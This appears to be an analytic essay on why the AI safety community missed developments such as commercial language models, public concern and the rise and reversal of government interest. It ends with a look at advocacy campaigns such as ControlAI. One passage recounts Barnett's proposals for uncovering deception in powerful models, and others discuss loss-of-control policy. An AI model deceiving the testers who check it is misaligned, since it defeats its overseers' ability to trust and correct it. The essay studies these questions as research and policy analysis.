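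One participant thought condescension had played a part. Most people the participant spoke to already considered it obvious that nobody should build a godlike AI, because they had seen films such as *The Terminator*. Community members knew the films got the details wrong, so they wrote long technical posts to replace a simple picture that had already led people to roughly the right conclusion.

### Being worried and voting on it

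The community then overestimated public concern. Somebody in the thread predicted that a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election would almost certainly take up AI, and that it might become one of the central issues, but it did not become one. AI Digest readers also overestimated public concern in their forecasts for 2025. At the end of that year, only 0.625% of Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem.

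This figure and those from the 2023 survey measure different things. In a group of 160 Americans, about 74 (46%) would say they are concerned about extinction from AI, and one (0.625%) would name technology as the country's biggest problem. That person might be thinking of social media or lost jobs. The surveys are more than two years apart, but no plausible change in opinion explains a gap that large. A question about AI reminds people of the subject, whereas people answering an open question about the country's problems name AI only if they think of it and put it ahead of prices, immigration, health care and everything else.

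Politicians have more reason to care about the second kind of answer. In a district of 100,000 voters with the same opinions, about 69,000 would disagree with a candidate who opposed a pause. But if only those who put technology first let it decide their vote, the candidate would lose at most 625 votes. A position on prices could lose the candidate far more, even if fewer people disagreed with it. This matches the third condition on Schubert's list, in which people can see a danger but give priority to more immediate concerns.

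The gap could close quickly if AI began to affect people's jobs or safety more directly, and the surprise of 2023 is a reason not to treat today's ranking as permanent. One participant in the thread thought a populist movement against AI could attract millions of supporters. The same person warned that a small, powerful elite could defeat or ignore them, because the military, company executives and officials in each country were all telling their leaders they needed AI.

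## Government interest and its reversals

Governments acted on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, even though few politicians stood to lose votes over it in 2023. Much of the AI safety community had expected governments to notice too late, or to take over the technology in secret. Some members then made the opposite mistake and planned as though the new interest would last.

### What people expected of states

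In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether political and business leaders could handle advanced AI without special help. He set out an argument for hope, crediting its structure to Carl Shulman, that leaders would probably take safety measures, as they had against asteroids, if visible signals came before powerful AI. Such signals were likely, on this argument, because progress in fields like computer vision and speech had mostly been smooth.

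Muehlhauser took little comfort from the argument. He wrote that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that their safety measures would probably fall short, and that there was more than a 10% chance of no visible signals at all.

His companion post, *Elites and AI*, gathered other people's opinions without claiming they were representative. Wei Dai foresaw a possible "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. The economist James Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would race each other even if both understood the danger. Christiano came closest to describing what happened in 2023. He expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and he expected governments to grow more concerned about safety as that became clear.

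Other writers expected states to build the AI themselves. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) imagined a government running an "AI Manhattan Project" so that no other country would have advanced AI until months or even years later. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of months could put one country many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. Gaps of that size are normal, since the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They also thought an AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large, recognisable equipment needed for a bomb.

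Brian Tomasik made a similar forecast late in 2013 in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He expected the US military to "confiscate the project from Google or Goldman Sachs" at some point, unless it was already ahead in secret. One reader disagreed, saying that most governments were "still in the process of noticing the internet" and might overlook AI until too late. If so, the reader added, people should probably encourage governments to keep overlooking it. Tomasik had asked for advice in private before posting because he worried that talk of an arms race might start one sooner. Anyone who shared that worry had a reason not to draft proposals for governments.

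In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also described what might lead a state to monitor private projects and nationalise one. He wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, but thought they would start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be imminent. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called this politically naive, not least because it assumed that technology firms were not already bound up with national security.

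Leading scientists voiced fears about AI in 2023, but no government nationalised an AI company. Bostrom had written that AI research requires only a personal computer, which would make it hard to monitor. But large language models need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so states could control access to the chips.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a small mathematical model to show why a race would be dangerous. In its simplest case, there are two teams that know each other's skill. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A team's progress is its skill minus *s*, and the team with more progress wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

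Suppose that the leader's skill is ahead by *d*. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's level. Overtaking pays if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or in other words *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the limit is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. If neither team has a lead, both cut safety to zero.

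Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another. They did not specify that the teams were countries, and the model fits the race between companies just as well.

### The first wave of action

The table lists the main steps governments took. The last column is a judgement about the main motive for each, since most had several.

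| Date | Action | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | Military and technological advantage |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Safety, including catastrophic risk |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration; Britain and the US launch AI safety institutes | Catastrophic risk |
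| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Industry and national dominance |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris | Investment and economic benefits |
| December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Industry |
| Early 2026 | The US designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Military use |
| September 2026 | The US and China agree on an AI safety channel | Accidents and loss of control |
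| October 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss military AI; Britain calls for permanent human control | Military decisions; loss of control |

The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, and Ord described them as a major sign of serious intent to control access to computing power. They were meant to hold back a rival and placed no safety requirements on American companies.

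President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Two days later, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. China and the US both signed the resulting declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". New government safety institutes would test such models and study their risks.

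In February 2024 Ord called all this an amazing shift in the Overton window in just 16 months. Even the Elders, a group of former world leaders, had said that AI without proper global regulation was an existential threat.

Governments were reacting openly to products that anyone could try, and they left companies to build AI. Some people had wrongly predicted that governments would ignore AI until the end, and others that they would build it in a secret state project. The community's lack of prepared proposals now mattered. *Our current big stupid*, a later LessWrong post, suggests that the community lacked them partly because members had considered it "gauche" to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal.

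### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett wrote his essay on the social response to AI risk in November 2023, soon after Biden signed the order. He took the order as a clear sign that society would give AI nearly the attention and diligence it deserved, and he expected regulation to become stricter and broader as models improved. He thought substantial regulation would probably come anyway, so he urged effective altruists to focus on improving it rather than pushing for it. He preferred cautious, expert-led policymaking to broad public campaigns.

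Barnett mainly feared rushed AI rules, which he thought might reduce some risks slightly while doing great harm elsewhere. There was a precedent in the copyright law that Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the copying itself was lawful.

He also estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the US would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might, for example, alter a model's weights to make it "drunk" and then interrogate it, or question many slightly different copies in the hope that one was honest. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing system that could withstand deception.

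Three years later Congress had imposed no such requirement, but this is weak evidence against Barnett's forecast. Someone who began at 75% and assumed the same chance in every year would have given a requirement only a 31% probability by now, and would still think it about 64% likely before 2035.

The essay was less accurate about how regulation would develop. One reader, surprised at how little party politics had affected AI, replied that AI safety was in a "privileged position". But a new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. Barnett had worried about too much badly designed regulation and paid little attention to the possibility that a government might soon reverse its own actions. His advice may also have had a downside, because public campaigns can build support that makes a rule harder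 to repeal.

Ord's talk included a lesson from Covid that was a better guide, though he did not apply it to AI. The pandemic brought people together at first, but as it dragged on they split along existing political and national lines. He concluded that unity against a common threat lasts a few months, and that anyone who wants to use it must act before polarisation sets in.

### The plan of 2024

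*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April 2026, sets out a strategy that many people in AI safety were following in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to pause under certain conditions and through agreed red lines.
2. Build AI strong enough to double or triple the productivity of research, and keep it under control with whatever methods work at that level.
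3. Use its labour to solve the remaining technical and policy problems.

People put the least effort into the third step, and many hoped they could simply "wing it".

Supporters of the plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that politicians and companies might accept conditional pauses like the one Anthropic had pledged in 2023. Making such a pledge requires little immediate sacrifice. Supporters therefore invested heavily in tests for dangerous abilities, which would both trigger a pause and help create the political will for one. They also invested in Anthropic, partly to gain influence.

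A reader objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a Berkeley centre where many AI safety researchers work, and not the whole field's plan. Others, including the team that runs LessWrong, had tried to keep different strategies possible. The series is good evidence about one influential group, and was written by someone who had helped make the original case for conditional commitments.

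By the writer's own account, the community carried out much of the plan, putting great effort into Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities and practical alignment methods. But the voluntary promises proved weak, and the more ambitious research programmes had not produced major results. AI also improved quickly enough that the writer could not rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028. The political conditions changed too. Watching the early results of the US election on 5 November 2024, the writer thought work on AI governance had moved to "hard mode".

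### The withdrawal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed an order directing officials to revise or rescind policies that stood in the way of American leadership in AI and to draw up a plan for global dominance in the field.

The Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, followed in February. France named it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and the benefits of AI than earlier summits had. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Neither the US nor Britain signed the final statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days, and in June the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

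The reasoning behind the American change dates back to at least 2013, when Tomasik's post quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on a discussion at the West Point military academy. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff whether the US might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI described the same attitude among governments in *On the rationality of deterring ASI*. They wrote that governments saw AI as "a means to military dominance", and that voluntary pauses by industry could not change this.

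State governments kept legislating, so in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge some state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on whether states complied. He exempted laws on child safety. A president can quickly cancel a predecessor's order, but a state law stays in force until a court, Congress or the state itself removes it. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models were therefore less vulnerable to a change of president than Biden's order was.

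Most government institutes and company safety teams still existed in 2026, and many had grown, which *Have we already lost?* counts among its reasons for optimism. It also notes that the American public remained very sceptical of AI, though over jobs and electricity rather than catastrophe. More unusually, it argues that American hostility had made European governments more willing to defy Washington if they came to fear AI. A reader doubted that an EU leader could do much to slow an American company, but pointed out that Taiwan's chip factories use Dutch equipment, which the Netherlands could refuse to supply.

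### The quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. *Have we already lost?* calls the designation a failed negotiating tactic.

Tomasik had expected the military to confiscate a leading AI project. Instead, the Pentagon wanted to use a private company's model on its own terms, and pressured the company when it refused. The government was strongly interested in AI, but for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

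The quarrel also exposed a weakness in the 2024 plan. By the series' estimate, Anthropic now employed most of the community's talent, weighted by skill. Readers called that an exaggeration and pointed to the many organisations working on policy and public opinion. Still, some members of the administration already believed AI safety was Anthropic's scheme to capture its regulators, so the community's closeness to the company was a political liability as well as a source of influence.

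One reader blamed the community for some of this, saying that Anthropic could have won allies on the right by publicly taking up evidence of racial bias in language models, and that those allies might then have told the Pentagon to back down. The reader also objected to the series' insults against the administration, arguing that nobody can solve a national problem "if half of voters believe you hate them".

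### Four kinds of interest in late 2026

*Have we already lost?* appeared at a low point in government interest, but governments returned to the subject within months. Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September, where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Bostrom had used as the title of his 2014 book.

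Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

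Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting that left separate trade disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. In the 2013 model, talks and export controls can work against each other. Talks improve safety if they reduce enmity. Export controls improve it if they widen the leader's advantage, but they can also increase enmity, so the safety level *d*/*e* rises only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity.

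The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had a narrower interest. It confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it act against a company that misdescribes its safeguards but gives it no obvious way to limit the capabilities of the company's next model.

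Concern about losing control of AI was most explicit in Britain. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, in what he calls a "Manchester Compact":

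- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute advised Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute had continued through a change of name and two changes of prime minister, and its staff could brief a government that wanted to act.

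A more immediate harm also influenced Burnham. Days earlier, somebody had attacked the computer systems of Britain's work and pensions ministry, and the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. Most of the domestic measures he described concerned this kind of threat, including a bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

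To address the risk of losing control of AI, Burnham offered a new cabinet committee, technical help for other countries and a proposal for talks. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. An effective international agreement would need US support, but the US president had rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham spoke.

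## Which causes explain which misses

In 2013, Christiano forecast that governments would become interested in AI. Someone had also outlined in advance most of the other developments that the community missed. The last two columns of the table contain judgements, and private writing from the period could still overturn some of them.

| Miss | Who foresaw it | How widely people heard it | Best-supported cause | Strength of evidence |
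|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models as the route to general AI | Amodei, in about 2017; Christiano in part, from 2016 | Amodei's document stayed private; Christiano's posts were public | Discounting | Moderate |
| Models that understand human values | Christiano, by his own account | Little, since he did not state it clearly in public | Discounting, close to ignorance | Weak |
| The pace of progress | Nobody on every measure | Forecasters published their numbers | Ordinary forecasting error, with some discounting | Strong on the error, weak on its cause |
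| Commercial release | Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013; Gwern, 2016 | LessWrong readers commented on a draft but mostly ignored later versions | Discounting | Strong |
| The race between safety-minded founders | Alexander, 2015; Hoffman, 2017 | Both published their warnings on blogs | Reputational pressure and discounting | Moderate |
| Public concern | Schubert, 2016; Grace, 2021; Hendrycks, 2022 | Schubert and Grace wrote for the community; Hendrycks changed his own plans | Discounting | Moderate |
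| Government interest and its reversal | Christiano, 2013, for the interest; no clear forecast of the reversal | A LessWrong post quoted Christiano | Discounting and taboo for the interest; perhaps ignorance for the reversal | Moderate for the interest, weak for the reversal |

### Whether anyone had described it before

Ignorance does not clearly explain any of the seven misses, though this depends on how detailed a forecast one expects. Sotala and Yampolskiy described the motive for commercial release but did not describe a single model that everyone would use. Christiano prepared for the possibility that general AI would be built without a great discovery, but did not single out text prediction. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for having no plan at all, though it is a fair one for lacking a detailed plan.

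The reversal of government interest comes closest to being unforeseeable. Neither Barnett's 2023 forecast nor the 2024 strategy made much allowance for a government cancelling its own rules. But the Republican platform had announced the repeal in advance, and Ord's lesson from Covid contained the general idea.

A group can also consider a possibility and set it aside, which can look like ignorance from outside. In November 2018, a few months before GPT-2 appeared, MIRI's *2018 update* raised the possibility that deep learning was "already on the brink of AGI" (general AI). The speed of recent progress had somewhat alarmed many of MIRI's staff. MIRI still put its new effort into finding an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, because it thought systems like those of the day would be too opaque to align. By then MIRI had considered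 deep learning as a route to general AI, but had decided that making such systems more robust was not worth its time.

### One good forecast in an unchanged world

Discounting fits more of the cases than any other cause, but naming it explains little about how intelligent people come to ignore a good argument. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Gloor thinks this happens because people forecast one quantity well but forget that the change they are forecasting will alter the rest of the world. They end up imagining a future whose parts don't fit together, which he calls "incongruent".

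He first noticed the mistake in his own forecasts of the Covid pandemic, where he had expected a much bigger difference between countries with and without lockdowns than there was. In a hypothetical example, two countries each start with 1,000 new infections a week. A lockdown in the first country keeps the number there. The second has no lockdown and infections double every week, so a simple forecast gives 1,024,000 a week after ten weeks, about a thousand times as many as in the first.

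But by week four, the second country already has 16,000 new infections a week. Its hospitals are filling up, and most people know somebody who is ill. If people now stay at home voluntarily and infections stop growing, the figure remains at 16,000. The lockdown still makes a large difference, but it is a factor of 16 instead of 1,000. The simple forecast is right about the doubling but leaves out this change in behaviour.

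Lockdowns saved fewer lives than Gloor had predicted, but they also cost the economy less, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. He therefore did not conclude that lockdowns were a mistake.

His AI example works the same way. Suppose somebody in 2019 correctly forecast that a computer would hold a fluent conversation by the end of 2022. If they assumed that nothing else would change, they would have expected alignment to remain a specialist subject that politicians had no reason to ask about. To do better, they would have had to consider who would be able to use the program and what those people would think of it. Even without knowing how the program worked, they could have predicted that millions of people would try it, including journalists and officials, and that many would wonder what the next version could do. Gloor considers it incongruent for AI to reach ChatGPT's level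 without causing a stir among people who had not been worried before.

The forecasts for 2025 support him on money, since AI Digest's respondents predicted test scores well but underestimated revenue. They also overestimated public concern, so people who try to imagine how the world will react can expect too strong a reaction.

Schubert suggested in the comments on Gloor's post that sleepwalk bias, the habit of underestimating how people respond to danger, explains both the Covid mistake and the surprise over ChatGPT. It does not explain the failure to expect commercial release, because the companies were responding to profit rather than danger. Gloor's diagnosis covers all three, and may also explain why Sotala's warning had so little effect. The community was mostly asking when AI would become superintelligent and whether anyone could contain it. Neither question required thinking about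 sales, so people could easily agree with an argument about sales and then forget it.

Euan McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) suggest another reason why warnings went unused. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he asked 17 AI safety experts, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract, theoretical arguments | 9 |
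| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 |
| Helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public support | 3 |

These numbers are minimums, because McLean did not raise every theme with everyone. Eight people called the community insular, but the other nine did not necessarily disagree. He sought a variety of opinions and backgrounds, not a representative sample. He also approached several people at MIRI, which many interviewees criticised, but none was available, so the organisation had little chance to answer.

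Insularity would make discounting more likely. Two of the eight thought that the computer scientists and mathematicians in the field undervalued other disciplines, and two wanted more contact with universities, where papers get more outside criticism than forum posts. Two more thought the community had too quickly dismissed people who work on AI's present harms, although both groups want independent audits and tests before release. Several of the misses were about how companies, voters and governments behave, and the community had few specialists in any of these.

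### The quasi-taboo on slowing AI down

The community's lack of proposals for governments is harder to explain by discounting alone. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI progress. According to Grace, they approved of not speeding it up, but usually answered proposals to slow it down with "of course not" and moved on.

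Grace found this odd because the same people had been willing to attempt something harder. In her caricature, they spend 15 years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and then give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that getting so many people to cooperate is unrealistic. She objected that people greeted the difficulties of alignment with enthusiasm but treated the difficulties of coordination as a reason not to start. She did not claim to know that slowing down was right.

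She had spent months collecting objections. Three came from a post by Scott Alexander:

- A slowdown would mostly affect the US and its more careful companies, so more reckless developers would get there first.
- Preventing that would require coordination with the whole world, including large and hostile countries.
- Campaigning against AI progress would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill helps safety researchers get a hearing.

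Grace replied to the first two that restraint is ordinary. By her account, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though countries never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Some useful technologies go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

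These cases show that a profitable or useful technology can go undeveloped for decades. They are weaker evidence about AI, where several rich companies were already competing and each new model earned money soon after release. Grace's broader point still holds. She thought people treated any obstacle that could not stop AI forever as if it would not delay it at all, when a delay of a few years might still be worth having.

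Grace agreed with a writer known as lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on talking about slowing down AI. She suspected that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, and that they dropped the idea before considering more ordinary options, such as persuading companies to agree on when to pause a release. Some of her friends also hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, or disliked sounding like enemies of technology.

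The evidence for a taboo is mixed. Alexander had discussed the idea on a popular blog, which would be strange if nobody could mention it, and people might sincerely have found his objections convincing. If they did, this was a case of discounting. But Grace noticed that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them in person, which suggests that they had not examined their reasons very closely. The later remark that members had considered it "gauche" to ask for a ban also suggests a taboo. Grace warned, however, that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might have been different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley.

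Alexander's third objection belongs under reputational pressure. Someone who avoids a subject because it would upset useful friends is protecting access to them, whether or not a general norm exists. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since when people avoid a subject for fear of offending, soon nobody raises it.

### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

MIRI announced that from 2018 it would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because a particular result seemed likely to improve safety.

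The policy followed from the kind of work MIRI was doing. It called its aim "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Its researchers could not tell in advance whether a clearer idea would help only with safety, and it could take years to find out. They used two pieces of mathematics to show how an insight about alignment might turn out. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible error in a calculation, and publishing it would not help anyone build a faster computer. Probability theory, however, was central to discovering the methods that identify pictures of cats.

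MIRI also thought secrecy would make its researchers more productive. Some of them had caught themselves avoiding lines of thought because they didn't yet know whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. MIRI compared its unfinished work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to others than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

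MIRI said in the announcement that it expected more trouble recruiting staff and raising money, and less useful criticism from outside. It called these drawbacks substantial and expected to face most of them in full.

This was an explicit norm, but it restricted technical results and did not forbid any subject. It would not have stopped a MIRI researcher from writing that companies would sell their models or that the public would become alarmed, so it does little to explain those misses. It may have made the technical misses last longer, because it reduced criticism of MIRI's choice of research in the years when GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared.

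Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, went further and argued that secrecy is a sign of weak results, because secret work gets little criticism and researchers with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. Her point about criticism is persuasive, and MIRI had said much the same. Her point about sharing is less persuasive, because MIRI was most worried about releasing powerful ideas and would have had the most reason to hide its best ones, and outsiders can't tell a strong secret result from a weak one.

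### Fear of sounding extreme

The best evidence of reputational pressure concerns the AI companies, and includes Ngo's account of how he feared alienating OpenAI. Three of McLean's interviewees also thought the community was too close to the leading companies. Safety researchers at these companies may benefit if their employer wins the race, and their contracts limit what they can say about their employer, in some cases for life. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to people very worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies.

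Gabriel Alfour makes a similar charge about politics. He devised the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Alfour, 2026), he argues that for a decade the community has kept finding alternatives to telling the public and politicians plainly about the risk of extinction. A rich donor can fund Anthropic, an engineer can test models and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions the risk. Each choice is defensible on its own, but Alfour thinks the pattern comes from fear, self-interest and a wish to seem sophisticated, which he calls "the Spectre".

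His evidence includes the advice ControlAI received before it began lobbying British politicians in late 2024. Many experts told the group that extinction, superintelligence and binding rules were too far outside the Overton window, and some suggested "current issues" instead. If those experts were themselves worried about extinction, they were advising the group not to raise in public a danger they believed in privately. ControlAI had done something similar in its early days to get funding, running short campaigns on other subjects, including one on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).

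Other explanations are more innocent. An adviser may sincerely expect a blunt message to fail. One commenter found the case for catastrophe quite solid but had no enthusiasm for stopping AI, because every method they could think of would give governments more control over computers and private life. Alfour's argument leaves little room for such reasons. He tells readers who want to object that they already have strong evidence and should ask why objections were their first thought. If disagreement is a symptom of the Spectre, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

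McLean's interviews do not settle whether the community was too timid. Of the six people who criticised its communication, four thought some voices were too extreme or strange. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the community was too scared to say things like "AI might take over".

### What ControlAI's signatures can show

By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. The statement they signed says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Alfour concluded that the experts had been wrong. A critic commenting on his essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, looked up five of them, and found just one who had spoken about superintelligence. Recently, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms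 of chatbots, which had nothing to do with extinction.

Without a comparison group, these figures cannot test every claim, but they can test the experts' warning that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. More than a hundred lawmakers heard about it and signed a statement, which is enough to refute the strong form of that warning, at least for Britain after 2024. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* also lists more than 30 supporters in Canada.

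Showing that bluntness works better than caution would require comparing how similar lawmakers respond to each kind of briefing. A fair test would randomly assign lawmakers to hear first about extinction or first about fraud or lost jobs, then compare how many in each group sign and how many later act. Nobody has published such a test of ControlAI's briefings. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were also probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the email.

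The nearest substitute is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, in which lgonza and a co-author compared the group with eight other British campaigns. By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, after about three policy advisers had worked for 16 months and held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. ControlAI ranked among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in the comparison.

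That ranking depends on which legislators are counted. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest sat in the unelected House of Lords. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives a similar split for the people García Martínez briefed in the first months. The next table uses the figures in the comparison but counts only MPs.

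| Campaign | What MPs signed | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A call for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

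By this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its task was harder, though, because MPs already knew about climate change and the EU, and signing a motion commits them to little. The comparison's authors also declare a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft.

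Alfour also blames the community for being ten years late in informing the public and politicians, and the signatures are least informative about this charge. ControlAI began two years after ChatGPT. Its statement opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which few people could have written before the open statement of May 2023. Alfour says he shows the 2023 statement to lawmakers more than any other piece of evidence. An expert who thought in 2016 that politicians would not listen may therefore have been right at the time, even if the same advice would have been wrong by 2025.

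Support from lawmakers has also changed little policy so far. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government said it did not support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Burnham announced a milder version of the G20 proposal in November, but he had other reasons to act, including a recent cyberattack.

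The people with the power to change policy mostly hear from the AI industry and its supporters. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and these groups from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which disagrees with Alfour about how to open the conversation, reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, yet the government's AI bill has stalled. Persuading people may be as easy as Alfour says, but it may not be enough to change policy.

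So the figures support part of his case, that by 2025 the community was overestimating the downsides of speaking plainly to politicians. They do not show how long it had been doing so, or whether people made this mistake because they feared for their own standing.

### A small field that expected a fast takeoff

The field's small size may explain some of the misses without any of the four causes, since so few people had to leave most things undone. In 2018 MIRI was the largest organisation devoted purely to existential risk from AI, according to *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported only three new research staff since its fundraiser the year before.

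The community's small size explains its lack of preparation better than its lack of foresight. Briefing every legislature takes a large staff, but one person can answer a blog post about commercial release in an afternoon. Not everyone available was doing technical work, either. In 2018 MIRI thought that outreach and field-building already made up most of the work on the safety of general AI, which was one reason it left them to others. Much of this effort went into interesting other researchers in the problem, and little of it prepared anyone for public attention.

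Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whom McLean interviewed, defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that there were no capable general models to experiment on at the time. He said that all the best work was now empirical, but that empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. This is a good answer to the complaint about too much theory, but it does not explain the misses about companies and governments, which researchers could have studied all along.

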